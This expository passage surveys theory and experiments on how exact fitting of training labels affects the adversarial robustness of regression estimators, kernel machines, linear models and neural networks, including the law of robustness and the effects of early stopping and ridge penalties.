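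Close fitting means that $\delta$ is at most a fixed multiple of $\sigma$, which includes exact fitting. The additional term then passes through three stages as the radius grows:

- While $nr^d$ is close to zero, the term is of order $nr^d$, because the attacker can rarely reach a training input.
- Once $r$ is of order $n^{-1/d}$, the attacker can usually reach at least one. The term stays above a positive constant, so the adversarial risk no longer converges to zero as $n$ grows.
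- When $nr^d$ exceeds a constant times $\log n$, the term is of order $\log(nr^d)$ and grows without limit, because the largest of $k$ squared Gaussian errors is about $2\sigma^2\ln k$.

In the last stage, an estimator that ignores the data and always predicts zero eventually has a lower worst-case risk, since $f^*$ is bounded.

The table illustrates these stages for $n=1{,}000$, $d=1$, $\beta=1$ and $\sigma=1$, with all constant factors set to 1.

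| Perturbation radius | $nr$ | Rate for all estimators | Additional term for exact fitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.0001 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.01 | about 1 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.02 | about 5 |

For $n=1000$, an attack starts to matter at a radius of about $n^{-1/3}=0.1$ for estimators in general, but at $n^{-5/3}=0.00001$ for interpolating estimators, which is 10,000 times smaller.

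### Why more data can hurt and more dimensions can help

If the perturbation radius stays the same, adding training data puts more noisy labels within the attacker's reach. Suppose the 10,000 training inputs in the earlier square now have numerical labels. An attacker with a radius of 0.05 can reach about 79 of them from a typical test input. Their largest label error is typically about $2.6\sigma$, so an attack on an interpolating estimator causes a squared error of about $7\sigma^2$ if $f^*=0$. With 1,000,000 training inputs, about 7,900 are within reach, the largest error is about $3.9\sigma$, and the squared error is about $15\sigma^2$.

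This is the curse of sample size. An estimator that averages nearby labels instead of fitting them avoids it, because the errors in those labels increasingly cancel as the training set grows. The harm also depends on the attack radius $r$. If $r$ shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/d}$ as the training set size $n$ grows, the number of training inputs within distance $r$ of a given input stays about the same.

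Higher dimension has the opposite effect because it spreads the training inputs further apart. With 1,000 inputs, the radius $n^{-1/d}$ at which the risk stops converging is 0.001 in one dimension, 0.03 in two and 0.5 in ten. For sufficiently smooth functions in five or more dimensions, attacks within a range of radii worsen the rate for all estimators, but interpolation does not worsen it further. With $d=10$, $\beta=2$ and $n=1{,}000$, the additional term stays below the rate for all estimators until the attack radius $r$ reaches about 0.42.

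More dimensions reduce what interpolation adds to the adversarial risk, but they also make the function harder to estimate. For $\beta=2$ and 1,000 training inputs, the standard rate rises from about 0.004 in one dimension to 0.14 in ten.

### Simulations and fuel consumption data

Peng and Yang tested the theory with 80 training inputs drawn uniformly between $-2$ and $2$. The true function was $f^*(x)=x^3-x$ and the noise had a variance of 0.5. The table gives the median loss over 100 repetitions.

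| Method | No attack | $r=0.05$ |
|---|---|---|
| Local polynomial regression | 0.072 | 0.158 |
| The same, moved to within 0.91 of every label | 0.072 | 0.203 |
| The same, moved to within 0.3 of every label | 0.072 | 0.489 |
| Singular-kernel interpolator | 0.093 | 0.827 |
| One nearest neighbour | 0.534 | 0.959 |
| Minimum-norm ReLU network | 0.823 | 2.639 |

The first three methods differ only at the training inputs, so comparing them isolates the effect of fitting the labels. Moving the function to within 0.3 of every label left the standard loss unchanged but tripled the loss under attack.

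The singular-kernel interpolator, the method of Chhor and colleagues, has the optimal standard rate. Its loss rose by 0.73 under attack. In this experiment, two training inputs lie within 0.05 of a test input on average, and for exact fitting with $f^*=0$ the additional term is about 0.7. The increase is thus about as large as the attacker could cause by moving the test input to the training input with the worst label within reach. The network did much worse than this interpolator even without an attack, so the network's high loss at $r=0.05$ is not due to the attack alone.

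More training data made the interpolator less accurate in a second task, with $f^*(x)=x+\cos(3x)$ and an attack radius of 0.1. As the training set grew from 80 to 300 examples, the average number of training inputs within that radius rose from 4 to 15. The interpolator's loss increased from 1.233 to 2.246, while that of local polynomial regression fell from 0.191 to 0.121.

Peng and Yang also trained a network with three hidden layers on Auto MPG, a dataset of 392 cars, to predict fuel economy from weight and horsepower. They scaled both features to the range 0 to 1 and let the attacker change each by up to 0.1. Between epochs 30 and 1,000, as the network fitted its 300 training labels more closely, the median standard risk over 100 random splits rose from 0.595 to 0.681. The adversarial risk rose from 1.313 to 3.042.

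Some of the adversarial risk is unavoidable because a heavier car with more horsepower uses more fuel. That part stays constant during training, so it cannot explain the increase. The size of the increase is uncertain, with reported standard errors at epoch 1,000 of 0.253 for the standard risk and 1.213 for the adversarial risk.

When the network received all the features, the adversarial risk grew less relative to the standard risk. This agrees with the theory about dimension, but the added features also carried useful information about fuel economy, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of dimension.

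### Stopping training early

In the two-feature test, the standard risk was lowest at epoch 30 and the adversarial risk at epoch 20. Hou, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks*, analyse early stopping for fully connected ReLU networks wide enough to behave like kernel machines with the neural tangent kernel. Their proof separates the adversarial risk into two parts:

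$$R_r(\hat f)\le 2\,\mathbb E\big(\hat f(X)-f^*(X)\big)^2+2\,\mathbb E\sup_{\|x'-X\|\le r}\big(\hat f(x')-\hat f(X)\big)^2.$$

The first part is twice the standard risk. The second measures how much the fitted function varies across the inputs the attacker can reach, and a bound on the function's norm limits this variation. An estimator is therefore robust if it is accurate on average and its norm stays bounded as the training set grows.

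Early stopping can achieve both. Training on the square loss fits the kernel's strongest patterns first, and these are mostly smooth. The sharp variations that fit individual label errors take longer and increase the norm. Let $s$ be the number of derivatives of $f^*$ whose squares have a finite average, with fractional values allowed. For $s>d/2$, Hou and colleagues prove that stopping at time

$$t^*=n^{(d+1)/(2s+d)}$$

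gives an adversarial risk of order $r^{2\min(1,s)}+n^{-2s/(2s+d)}$. No estimator has a better rate for these functions. Time here refers to gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

The stopping time depends on $s$, which is unknown in practice. It does not depend on the perturbation radius, so the same order of training time is best for both the standard and the adversarial risk. This does not conflict with the car data, because the theorem gives the training time only up to a constant factor, and 20 and 30 epochs differ only by such a factor.

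A network trained until it fits every label converges to the minimum-norm interpolant. Hou and colleagues prove that, with Gaussian noise and a bounded true function, the adversarial risk of this interpolant is at least a constant times $\log(nr^d)$ whenever $nr^d$ goes to infinity. Within a ball that contains several training inputs, the interpolant must take values close to both the highest and the lowest label, and the difference between these labels grows with the number of inputs in the ball.

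The same bound holds before the fit is exact, once the training time exceeds $n^{1+6/d}$. The network is slowest to fit the two closest training inputs, because they are nearly identical but have different labels. Their distance is typically about $n^{-2/d}$, so a time somewhat longer than $n^{1+2/d}$ would usually be enough. The longer time in the theorem allows for unusually close pairs.

The theorem guarantees damage only long after the best stopping time. With $n=100$ and $d=s=1$, the best stopping time is about 22, up to a constant factor, while the guarantee begins at $10^{14}$. The theorems do not determine when, between those times, the adversarial risk starts to rise.

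Hou and colleagues prove the same result for a kernel adapted from Haas and colleagues, which adds a spike of height $n^{-1/5}$ and width $n^{-3/d}$ to the neural tangent kernel. For smooth true functions that vanish near the edge of the cube, the interpolant's standard risk approaches the best possible value, so its overfitting is benign. But its adversarial risk grows at least as fast as $\log(nr^d)$, because an attacker can move an input onto a spike.

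In experiments with the exact kernel formula, the adversarial risk first fell and then rose during training on artificial data in one and five dimensions and on medical data from diabetes patients. It rose dramatically on the one-dimensional data and levelled off above its minimum on the other two datasets. The standard risk also fell and then rose, so some of the rise in adversarial risk would have occurred without an attacker.

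The researchers also tried to remove the spikes after training by evaluating the fitted function at many noisy copies of each test input, discarding the highest and lowest outputs, and averaging the rest. In one dimension, this kept the adversarial risk stable even at training times approaching $10^6$. It worked poorly on the five-dimensional and medical data, so it is not a general substitute for stopping early.

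Stopping training early is not always best when the dimension grows with the amount of data. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs on 7,000 CIFAR-10 images, 1,400 of which were automobiles with random labels. Small or shallow networks became less accurate on new cats and dogs as they fitted the random labels, but larger, deeper convolutional networks were most accurate after they had fitted all the random labels.

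Boncoraglio and Zdeborová prove that, in a simplified classification task with noisy labels, a kernel machine can reach its lowest test error when it fits its training data exactly. This requires a particular balance between the part of the kernel that learns the general rule and the part that fits individual labels. They study only the standard test error, so it remains unknown whether exact fitting would also minimize the adversarial error.

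### Assumptions about the noise, the loss and the data

Minimax results describe the hardest function in a class, which may be much harder than the functions that arise in practice. This objection applies to the rate for all estimators but not to the extra error from interpolation, which Peng and Yang derive using a function that is zero everywhere, the easiest one to learn. The lower bound of Hou and colleagues is more general, since it holds for every bounded true function.

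The risk can grow without limit because Gaussian noise is unbounded. If no label error exceeds $M$, the additional term is at most $M^2$. An interpolating estimator's adversarial risk would then still fail to converge once the attacker could usually reach a training input, but fitted noise would not make it diverge. The square loss also makes the growth faster by giving extra weight to the largest errors. With absolute errors, the additional term would grow like $\sqrt{\log(nr^d)}$ instead of $\log(nr^d)$.

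Peng and Yang apply their theory to deep networks by assuming a mean squared training error of at most a constant times $\sigma^2/n$, which ensures that the network fits every label closely. With 10,000 examples and a constant of 1, the mean squared training error must be at most 0.01% of the noise variance. A network with a larger training error can still be vulnerable at the labels it does fit, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

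For image data, the most restrictive assumptions are that the dimension is fixed and that the inputs fill the whole cube. If the 60,000 MNIST training images were spread evenly over all possible images, an $\ell_\infty$ ball would need a radius of about 0.49 to contain one of them on average, which means an attacker could change every pixel by almost half the brightness range. Real images are far more concentrated, but the theorems do not cover such data.

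## What exact fitting costs under attack in high-dimensional models

A linear model can overfit benignly by spreading the label noise over many directions in which the inputs hardly vary. New inputs almost never align with the weights that store the noise, but an attacker can choose a perturbation that does.

### How fitted noise lengthens the weight vector

Suppose there are 1,000 training examples whose inputs have one strong direction with variance 1 and 100,000 weak directions with variance 0.0001 each. The true value is the coordinate in the strong direction, so the true weight vector has length 1. The label noise also has variance 1.

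The weak part of each training input has a squared length of about 10, and the weak parts of different inputs are nearly perpendicular. To reproduce a label error $\xi_i$ at $x_i$ alone, the minimum-norm interpolant adds about $\xi_i/10$ times the weak part of $x_i$ to its weight vector. Each addition raises the squared length of the weight vector by $\xi_i^2/10$, so 1,000 additions raise it by about 100. The fitted weight vector is therefore about 10 times as long as the true one.

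On a new input, these extra weights add an error with a variance of only $0.0001\times100=0.01$. The table compares the interpolant with the true function and with a predictor that always outputs zero. Both kinds of perturbation have length 0.1, about 3% of the length of a typical input.

| Predictor | Standard risk | Risk under random noise | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| True function | 0 | 0.0000001 | 0.01 |
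| Minimum-norm interpolant | 0.0112 | 0.0112 | 1.2 |
| Always zero | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Random noise adds only about 0.00001 to the interpolant's risk, because its effect on a linear predictor's squared error is smaller than an attack's by a factor of the dimension. Under attack, the interpolant does worse than a predictor that ignores its input. The attack changes each weak coordinate by only about 0.0003, or 3% of that coordinate's standard deviation, but all 100,000 changes push the output in the same direction.

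### Benign overfitting under attack

Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, prove that this happens in general when a linear model overfits benignly. Their labels have mean $\theta\cdot x$ and noise variance $\sigma^2$, and the inputs satisfy the assumptions of Bartlett and colleagues. For a fitted weight vector $\hat\theta$ and an $\ell_2$ perturbation radius $r$, the adversarial risk $R_r$ and the standard risk $R_0$ satisfy

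$$r^2\,\mathbb E\|\hat\theta\|_2^2+R_0\;\le\;R_r\;\le\;2\big(r^2\,\mathbb E\|\hat\theta\|_2^2+R_0\big).$$

If the standard risk is small, the adversarial risk therefore depends almost entirely on the length of the weight vector.

Let $k^*$ be the number of strong directions and $S$ the total variance of all the weaker ones. As before, benign overfitting requires $k^*/n$ and $n/R_{k^*}$ to go to zero as $n$ grows. To ensure that the interpolant recovers the signal, the part of the true value that depends on the weak directions and the error from shrinking the strong weights must also vanish. This error is measured by $(S/n)^2\sum_{i\le k^*}\theta_i^2/\lambda_i$, where $\lambda_i$ is the variance in direction $i$.

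If the noise variance is also much larger than $S/n$, the standard risk of the minimum-norm interpolant goes to zero while its adversarial risk satisfies

$$R_r\ge C\,r^2\,\frac{n\sigma^2}{S}$$

for some positive constant $C$. The right-hand side grows without limit for any fixed $r>0$. The true function's adversarial risk is only $r^2\|\theta\|_2^2$, so the vulnerability comes from the fitted noise. Without label noise, the interpolant is a projection of $\theta$ and cannot be longer than $\theta$ itself.

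A larger $S$ would shorten the weight vector, but $S$ also acts as a ridge penalty on the strong weights, so too large an $S$ would worsen the average predictions. In the example, $S=10$ and $n=1{,}000$, so the strong weight shrinks by only 1%.

The result is about squared error and does not apply directly to classification. A long weight vector does not harm a classifier if its outputs are too large for the attacker to reverse their sign. In the example, an attack of length 0.1 can reverse the sign of the interpolant's output on about 69% of inputs, compared with 8% for the true function. Classes that were further apart would be harder to confuse.

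Chen, Cao and Gu (2021), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, study adversarially trained linear classifiers on data from a mixture of light-tailed distributions. They prove that, under moderate perturbations, such a classifier can overfit noisy labels and still have near-optimal standard and adversarial risk. Hao and Zhang consider this result compatible with their own theorem because the label noise in that setting is low.

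### Adding a ridge penalty

A ridge penalty $\tau$ shortens the weight vector at the price of an inexact fit:

$$\hat\theta_\tau=X^\top(XX^\top+n\tau I)^{-1}y.$$

In the example, setting $n\tau=90$ raises the total penalty on the strong weight from 10 to 100. The predictor then leaves about 90% of each label error unfitted, and the weight vector's length falls from 10 to about 1.4. The adversarial risk drops from 1.2 to about 0.05, and the standard risk also falls slightly, from 0.0112 to 0.0092.

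Hao and Zhang show that this is not always possible. Their second theorem adds the conditions that the input variances and the true weights fall off slowly from one direction to the next, and that the noise does not drown out the signal. The example fails these conditions because its whole signal lies in one direction. Where they hold, every penalty $\tau>0$ gives

$$\frac{R_0(\hat\theta_\tau)}{\|\theta\|_2^2\,R_0(\hat\theta_0)}+\frac{R_r(\hat\theta_\tau)}{r^2}\;\to\;\infty.$$

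A very small penalty leaves the weight vector long. A penalty above the largest variance shrinks even the strongest weights, so the predictor does little better than one that always predicts zero. Between these extremes, either the adversarial risk grows without limit or the standard risk becomes many times larger than the interpolant's.

This trade-off concerns how fast the standard risk falls, and it does not rule out a penalty that makes the predictor both accurate and robust in the limit. In one of Hao and Zhang's examples, the variances are $i^{-(1+1/\sqrt n)}$, the squared true weights are $1/(i\ln^2(i+1))$ and the noise variance is $n^{-1/4}$. The interpolant's standard risk falls at least as fast as about $n^{-1/2}$, but the squared length of its weight vector grows like $n^{1/4}$. A direct calculation shows that the penalty $\tau=n^{-3/8}$ keeps the length bounded. The standard risk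 of this more robust predictor still goes to zero as $n$ grows, though no faster than about $n^{-3/8}$, ignoring logarithmic factors.

### Very wide networks

Hao and Zhang extend the first theorem to two-layer ReLU networks in the NTK regime. For high-dimensional inputs, they show that the kernel matrix is close to

$$a\,\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top+\frac{1}{2d}\Big(XX^\top+0.68\,\ell\,I\Big),$$

where $\ell$ is the total variance of the inputs, $a$ is a constant and $\mathbf 1$ is a vector of ones. Apart from the constant term, the network treats its training data like a linear model with a built-in ridge penalty of $0.68\,\ell$. That penalty is too small to prevent the problem. The standard risk goes to zero under the theorem's conditions, while the adversarial risk is at least a constant times $r^2\sigma^2nS/\ell^2$, which grows without limit.

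Those conditions are far from common practice. The inputs must have many more dimensions than there are training examples, whereas CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 dimensions each. The number of hidden units must also be much larger than the square of the input dimension, which is over nine million for these images. The proof sketch approximates the adversarial risk by $r^2$ times the average squared gradient, which is accurate only for small perturbations.

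### The law of robustness

Adding parameters gives a model more ways to fit the same labels, so a larger model might fit them more smoothly. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, calculate how many parameters a smooth fit requires. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant $\mathrm{Lip}(f)$, the greatest change in output per unit change in input. If $\mathrm{Lip}(f) = L$, an attack of length $r$ can change the output by at most $Lr$.

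Their theorem covers models with $p$ parameters of bounded size, where small changes to the parameters make small changes to the function. The inputs have $d$ dimensions and length about 1, and the labels lie between $-1$ and $1$. With high probability, every function in the model whose mean squared training error is at most $\sigma^2-\epsilon$ has

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\;\gtrsim\;\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}},$$

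up to constants and logarithmic factors. Here $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance, so the function must fit the labels better than the true function does. For an exact fit, $\epsilon=\sigma^2$. Training that stops when the error reaches the noise level escapes the bound.

The theorem assumes isoperimetry, which means that a smooth function takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs. Formally, there is a constant $c$ such that every bounded function with Lipschitz constant $L$ satisfies

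$$\Pr\big[|f(x)-\mathbb E f(x)|\ge t\big]\le2\exp\!\left(-\frac{dt^2}{2cL^2}\right).$$

Gaussian inputs and inputs spread evenly over a sphere satisfy isoperimetry. The theorem also covers mixtures of such distributions. Hoeffding's inequality gives a similar bound for any bounded function, without the factor $d$. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) points out that isoperimetry gives a stronger bound only when $L<\sqrt{d/c}$, which is about 55 for $d=3{,}072$ and $c=1$.

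The idea of the proof is to bound the probability that one fixed function fits random labels of $-1$ and $+1$. By isoperimetry, a function with a small Lipschitz constant $L$ cannot equal $+1$ on a sizeable share of inputs and $-1$ on another, so at least one of these two sets has probability at most about $e^{-d/L^2}$. About half of the $n$ labels require an input from that rare set, so the function fits all of them with probability at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$.

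Among $N$ functions, the chance that any of them fits is at most

$$N\,e^{-nd/L^2}=\exp\!\left(\ln N-\frac{nd}{L^2}\right).$$

A model with $p$ parameters contains infinitely many functions, but rounding each parameter to a fine grid leaves a finite number $N$, where $\ln N$ equals $p$ up to a logarithmic factor. Therefore, if $L$ is much smaller than $\sqrt{nd/p}$, the model almost certainly contains no function that fits the data exactly. Bubeck and Sellke handle approximate fits by applying the same counting argument to the correlation between the function and the label noise.

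### What the bound gives for a realistic model

With $n=50{,}000$ training images, $d=3{,}072$ and $p=10$ million parameters, the central quantity is

$$\sqrt{\frac{50{,}000\times3{,}072}{10{,}000{,}000}}\approx3.9.$$

If the labels are purely random values of $-1$ and $+1$, $\sigma=1$ and an exact fit leaves this figure unchanged. If only 10% of $\pm1$ labels are flipped, $\sigma=0.6$ and the figure is about 2.4. Reducing the square root to 1 would take about 154 million parameters, or $d$ parameters per training example.

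A simple construction shows where the 3.9 comes from. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere are more than 1 apart, so a function can fit the data by placing a separate smooth bump at each training input, with the label as its height. Storing all the inputs and labels takes $n(d+1)$ parameters, but 10 million parameters can store only about 200 coordinates per input. Projecting the inputs onto 200 dimensions shrinks the distances between them by a factor of $\sqrt{3072/200}\approx3.9$, so the bumps must be steeper by the same factor. This matches the law's dependence on $n$, $d$ and $p$.

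The figure of 3.9 is a scaling estimate of the required slope, not a guaranteed minimum. With $c=1$, the explicit constants in Bubeck and Sellke's theorem for finite sets of functions would reduce it to below 0.04. Fitting two random points on the unit sphere with opposite labels already requires a slope of about 1.4, because the output must change by 2 over a distance of about 1.4.

Bubeck and Sellke also compare the law with experiments by Madry and colleagues on MNIST, but stress that the comparison is speculative. Accuracy under attack jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at three million. If the images have an effective dimension between 15 and 150, the law predicts that a robust fit needs one to ten million parameters. The prediction has roughly the right order of magnitude, but the experiments measured accuracy on test images under $\ell_\infty$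 attacks, while the law relates training error to an $\ell_2$ Lipschitz constant.

### Other data distributions and losses

Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, prove a lower bound of order $\sqrt{n/p}$ for any distribution of inputs in a ball of radius 1. Without the isoperimetry assumption, the bound is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt d$, and for the CIFAR-sized example it is only about 0.07. Wu and colleagues infer that about $n$ parameters may be enough for a robust fit, and they cite ImageNet models with 10 to 100 million parameters. Bubeck and Sellke had estimated that ImageNet would need 10 to 100 billion. The weaker bound does not settle this disagreement, because a lower bound does not show that a model of the smaller size can fit the data smoothly.

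Wu and colleagues also present their bound as confirming an earlier conjecture by Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj about two-layer networks. *Fundamental tradeoffs between memorization and robustness* (Dohmatob, 2021) states that conjecture in the form $\sqrt{n/k}$, where $k$ is the number of hidden units. A two-layer network has $p \approx kd$ parameters, so this is about $\sqrt{nd/p}$, which is larger than the bound of Wu and colleagues by a factor of $\sqrt d$.

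Their second bound holds for models of any size. Every function that fits the labels with error below the noise level has a Lipschitz constant of at least order $n^{1/d}$, because training inputs with different labels end up close together. For 50,000 examples, $n^{1/d}$ is about 37 in three dimensions but only 1.004 in 3,072. This agrees with Peng and Yang's finding that more data can make interpolation less robust and that more dimensions reduce this loss of robustness.

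*A direct proof of a unified law of robustness* (Das, Batra and Srivastava, 2024) extends the law to cross-entropy and a wider family of losses called Bregman divergences. The proof relies on the fact that, for all of these losses, the best prediction at each input is the average label. The general bound for a model with $K$ outputs is smaller by a factor of about $K$, so with ten classes the figure of 3.9 becomes 0.39, again before constants and logarithmic factors.

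### A steep function can still be hard to attack

Peng and Yang point out that such results use the Lipschitz constant as a proxy for robustness and do not bound the adversarial risk itself. A small Lipschitz constant guarantees robustness everywhere, but a large one shows only that the function is steep somewhere, possibly far from almost every test input.

For example, suppose we start with an accurate, smooth function on a high-dimensional sphere and add a bump of radius 0.5 at each training input, just high enough to reproduce its noisy label. The resulting function interpolates the data and is steep at the bumps, but almost every test input is too far from the training inputs for a short attack to reach a bump, as in Paleka and Sanyal's example on a sphere. Bubeck and Sellke note that an interpolating function can even have an exponentially small average squared gradient.

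Evidence about typical inputs therefore requires a different measure. Dohmatob uses the root-mean-square gradient,

$$\sqrt{\mathbb E\|\nabla f(x)\|_2^2},$$

where $x$ is a random point on the unit sphere and the gradient counts only changes along the sphere. Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli (2023), in *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness*, use the sensitivity $\|z\|_2\|\nabla f(z)\|_2$ at a random test input $z$. Multiplying by $\|z\|_2$ makes the result independent of the scale of the inputs. If the sensitivity is 10, an attack of 1% of the input's length changes the output by about 0.1, as long as the gradient stays roughly constant.

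### Whether larger models reach the bound

Both papers study two-layer networks that are linear in their trained parameters. In a random-features model, the first layer keeps its random weights and training changes only the second. In an NTK model, training adjusts the first layer in a linear approximation of the network. The table gives orders of magnitude for fitting noisy labels, ignoring logarithmic factors.

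| Model | Gradient or sensitivity | Main conditions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random features or NTK, infinite width | At least $\sqrt n$ | $d>n$; activations such as ReLU | Dohmatob |
| Random features, finite width | At least $\sqrt n$ | $k$ proportional to $d$ | Dohmatob |
| NTK, finite width | At least $\sqrt{n/k}$ | $k$ proportional to $d$, at most of order $n$ | Dohmatob |
| Random features, very wide | At least $n^{1/6}$ | $k$ much larger than $n$ and $d$; $n$ well below $d^{3/2}$; non-zero average slope | Bombari and colleagues |
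| NTK, even activation | At most $\sqrt{nd/p}$ | $n$ at most of order $k$, $k$ at most of order $d$ | Bombari and colleagues |

A network with infinitely many parameters always satisfies the law of robustness, because the lower bound $\sqrt{nd/p}$ is then zero. The infinitely wide networks in the first row still have large gradients at typical inputs, because the number of parameters the law requires is necessary for robustness but not sufficient. The severe vulnerability that Hao and Zhang found in very wide networks is therefore consistent with Bubeck and Sellke's result.

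The size of the gradient depends largely on the activation function. Activations such as ReLU and tanh pass on a linear copy of the input, and the interpolant uses this copy to fit part of the noise. As in the linear example, the squared length of the resulting weights is $n\sigma^2$ divided by the total variance of the inputs, up to a constant factor. On the unit sphere that variance is 1, so the gradient is of order $\sqrt n$ regardless of the number of hidden units.

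An even activation, such as $\phi(x)=x^2$, gives the same output for $x$ and $-x$, so its average slope over Gaussian inputs is zero and the linear copy disappears. Bombari and colleagues prove that the sensitivity of an NTK model with such an activation falls as $p$ grows, at the rate the law of robustness permits. The theorem requires that the number of training examples be at most about the number of input dimensions, so it does not cover the full CIFAR-10 dataset.

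The experiments used artificial data with 1,000 dimensions and pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10. On the artificial data, the sensitivity of NTK models with $\phi(x)=x^2$ kept falling as the models grew, while with tanh it levelled off at a value about ten times higher. The difference between the two activations was still visible on the images.

Adding training examples can also raise the gradient and test error over some range. Dohmatob trained finite NTK models with 50 input dimensions and 40 hidden units on 20 to 3,020 examples. The average gradient rose sharply near 2,000 examples, where the number of examples equals the number of trained parameters and the model can only just fit the labels. Test error peaked at the same point. More label noise made both peaks higher, while a ridge penalty lowered the gradient and removed the peaks.

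These experiments and theorems concern models whose features stay fixed during training. Ordinary networks also learn their features, and Dohmatob leaves the analysis of fully trained networks open.

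## Adversarial vulnerability when the labels are clean

If every training label equals the true value, the true function fits the data exactly. An exact fit then does not force a model to make errors, and the extra term that Peng and Yang derive for interpolating estimators is zero. Yet Sanyal and colleagues found that removing wrong labels is not enough to make a network robust. Many functions fit clean data exactly, and some are far more robust than others, so the remaining vulnerability must depend on which of these functions training produces and on how much robustness the data allow.

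### Linear regression without label noise

Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021), in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*, calculate the adversarial risk of linear regression when each label is exactly $\theta\cdot x$. The inputs have $d$ independent standard Gaussian coordinates, and there are fewer training examples than dimensions. The attacker can only use perturbations perpendicular to $\theta$, which leave the correct answer unchanged, so the true function has zero adversarial risk at every perturbation radius.

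Let $a$ be the error of the fitted weight vector along $\theta$, and $b$ the length of its component perpendicular to $\theta$. The prediction error on a new input is Gaussian with variance $a^2+b^2$, and an attack of length $r$ can add $rb$ to its size. Averaging the squared error gives

$$R_r=a^2+b^2+2\sqrt{\tfrac2\pi}\;r\,b\sqrt{a^2+b^2}+r^2b^2.$$

The minimum-norm interpolant is the projection of $\theta$ onto the span of the training inputs. It has the wrong component $b$ because there are too few examples to determine $\theta$. Their formulas give the following values for 1,000 examples in 4,000 dimensions, with $\theta$ of length 1 and $r=0.4$, which is about 0.6% of the length of a typical input. Here $\lambda$ is the coefficient on the squared norm in the ridge penalty, which is added to the mean squared training error.

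| Predictor | $a^2$ | $b^2$ | Standard risk | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpolant, $\lambda=0$ | 0.563 | 0.188 | 0.750 | 1.019 |
| Ridge, $\lambda=3$ | 0.750 | 0.058 | 0.808 | 0.955 |
| Always zero | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Under attack, the interpolant does slightly worse than always predicting zero. The ridge penalty shrinks the whole weight vector, so it reduces both the useful component and the wrong one. Interpolation minimizes the standard risk, which gives equal weight to errors in the two components, but the attack increases only the error from the wrong component.

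Near $\lambda=0$, the standard risk grows in proportion to $\lambda^2$, while $b^2$ falls in proportion to $\lambda$. A penalty of 0.1 raises the standard risk by 0.0003 and lowers $b^2$ by 0.012. So for any $r>0$, some positive penalty gives a lower adversarial risk than interpolation.

For a fixed radius, this damage stays bounded, unlike the damage from label noise in Hao and Zhang's theorem.

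### Linear classification and wrong labels that help

Donhauser and colleagues study linear classifiers trained adversarially against $\ell_\infty$ attacks, on data whose correct class depends only on the first coordinate. When the dimension $d$ is much larger than the number of examples $n$, a classifier can fit every training example even after the attacker has perturbed it. Unregularized training then approaches the classifier with the widest margin, which keeps the closest perturbed example as far from the boundary as possible. The researchers derive formulas for this classifier's adversarial risk as $n$ and $d$ grow in proportion, and show that a ridge penalty lowers the risk.

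They suggest an explanation, which they support with simulations but do not prove. The widest-margin classifier has to put weight on many irrelevant coordinates to keep even the hardest examples away from the boundary. An $\ell_\infty$ attack of size $\epsilon$ changes the output by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights on those coordinates. A ridge penalty allows a smaller margin on the hardest examples, so the classifier can rely on fewer coordinates.

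Suppose a weight vector of length 1 in 8,000 dimensions puts 0.9 on the relevant coordinate and spreads the remaining length evenly over all the others. An attack with $\epsilon=0.1$ on those other coordinates can shift the output by 3.9, while outputs on new inputs have a standard deviation of 1. If the remaining length is spread over only ten coordinates, the shift is at most 0.14.

When Donhauser and colleagues flipped a moderate share of the training labels in this setting, the adversarial risk of the unregularized classifier fell. Fitting the data too closely had made the classifier less robust, and with the wrong labels it could no longer fit all the perturbed examples. A well-chosen ridge penalty still gave a lower adversarial risk at every noise level.

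The researchers found a similar effect in small networks trained to distinguish the digits 1 and 3. They first removed every MNIST image that took any of three networks more than 100 epochs to fit, which should eliminate most wrong or ambiguous labels. Networks trained on 2,000 of the remaining images were still more robust when training stopped early than when it continued to convergence. Peng and Yang object that the theoretical results depend heavily on the data distribution and the linear model, and that other interpolating methods might do better.

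### How small weights can make a network fragile

In networks, the training algorithm determines which interpolating function one gets. Consider a ReLU network with one hidden layer that already classifies every training example correctly. Further training on the cross-entropy loss keeps increasing its weights, and their direction approaches a stationary point of the problem

$$\min_w\ \|w\|_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_if(w;x_i)\ge1\ \text{ for all }i,$$

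where the labels $y_i$ are $-1$ or $+1$. Lyu and Li, and Ji and Telgarsky, proved this for gradient descent with infinitely small steps. For a linear classifier, the solution is also the one whose boundary is furthest from the training inputs. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, show that this can fail badly for ReLU networks.

In their example, there is one training input of length $\sqrt d$ along each of the $d$ coordinate axes, and half of the labels are positive. Each network has one hidden neuron per input, and its output adds the positive neurons and subtracts the negative ones. Neuron $j$ computes

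$$\max\!\left(0,\frac{2x_j\cdot x}{d}-1\right)\qquad\text{or}\qquad\max\!\left(0,\frac{x_j\cdot x}{d}\right).$$

Both versions reproduce every label exactly. With $d=10{,}000$, the inputs have length 100. In the network with the bias of $-1$, a perturbation shorter than 50 cannot activate any other neuron or switch off the active one, so it cannot change the predicted label.

Without the bias, every inactive neuron is exactly at its threshold. A perturbation of length 2.83 can raise each of the 5,000 negative neurons by 0.0004, which lowers the output from 1 to $-1$. But the weights and bias of each neuron in this network have a combined length of about 0.01, compared with 1 in the robust network, so the pressure towards small weights favours the fragile one.

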